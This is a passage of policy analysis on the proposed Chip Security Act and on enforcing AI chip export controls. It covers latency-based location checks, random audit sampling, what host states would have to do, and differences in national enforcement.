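Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott has signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Of these, the Chip Security Act deals most directly with diversion. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

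The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, let officials reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical checks such as periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits and that a year is too long to wait.

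The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Huang testified that Nvidia had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps to locate its chips, which supports Foster's account.

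The strictest option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest cities are about 2,000 kilometres away, but not Malaysia. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China. The chip might still be in Singapore on a slow connection, so a late reply should lead to an inspection but does not by itself prove that the chip has left.

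Inspectors also need to choose which machines they check. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 servers and 50 are missing. If inspectors ask to see 30 machines picked at random from the inventory, they have about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance can be zero if the operator picks the 30. Huang's account of the boxes at Megaspeed suggests why this matters, and it supports Rehman's objection to audits that give the operator time to prepare.

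Each mechanism requires something different from the state where the chip is.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | What the host state would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the chip | How far the chip can be from a trusted server | Allow servers and location data to leave the country; investigate chips that stop answering |
| On-site audit | Whether a machine is in the building that day | Admit foreign inspectors, or send its own |
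| Company attestation | What the owner claims | Punish false statements |

Singapore has shown that it will admit American inspectors, and it can prosecute false statements to suppliers under its fraud law. Malaysia's permit rule would give officials a reason to question a company whose chips had moved. Neither government has publicly agreed to act on an automatic alert from Nvidia or Commerce. Without such an agreement, Washington could learn within minutes that a chip had gone missing and then wait months for someone to inspect the warehouse.

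Buyers worry about who would hold the location data and whether the same mechanism could switch chips off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Mandatory tracking would make it easier to spread such suspicions among customers in countries that Washington wants to keep using American hardware.

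Tracking also verifies where a chip is but not who is using it. A server that never leaves Malaysia can still train models for a Chinese company over the internet, which is why Commerce wrote its November rule on remote access. The Chip Security Act does not cover HBM sold separately, chipmaking tools or their spare parts, so it would not help officials find an immersion machine that a Chinese group had moved between factories.

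### Effort, law and exposure

The United States has brought most of the known cases, but the number of cases is a poor measure of how hard a government tries to enforce its controls. It also depends on how many risky sales a country's firms make and how many of those sales its law forbids. American firms design most AI chips and sell many of the chipmaking tools, and American law covers foreign-made goods and restricts sales to named buyers, so the United States would have the most cases even if every government tried equally hard.

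The Applied Materials case mostly reflects differences between national laws, because the tools passed through South Korea and broke only an American rule. The outcome of the Megaspeed case so far does too, since both governments investigated the company but only one could restrict it without a conviction. Part of this gap may close, because Taiwan has promised in a trade agreement with the United States to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations, according to Just Security. If it does, Taiwanese prosecutors could prosecute chip diversions that only Washington can pursue now.

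The Netherlands has found few violations in exports of chipmaking tools, probably mostly because ASML is a single large company with a few dozen Chinese customers and too much at stake to ship a machine secretly. Logistics hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia have thousands of small firms that can close and reopen under other names, so they would find more violations than the Netherlands even if they searched less carefully.

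Unequal effort shows most clearly where a government has both the legal power to act and the controlled goods on its territory. Malaysia has had a permit rule since July 2025 and is a major destination for AI servers and HBM, but it has announced no penalty. The rule is new and investigations are under way, so a lack of staff may explain this. The United States has stronger powers but has also been slow to use them, taking about two years to act against Megaspeed after it first suspected diversion.

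Even this rough judgement isn't possible for licensing, because the published figures would look much the same whether Japan and the Netherlands approved or refused every application for a restricted Chinese factory.
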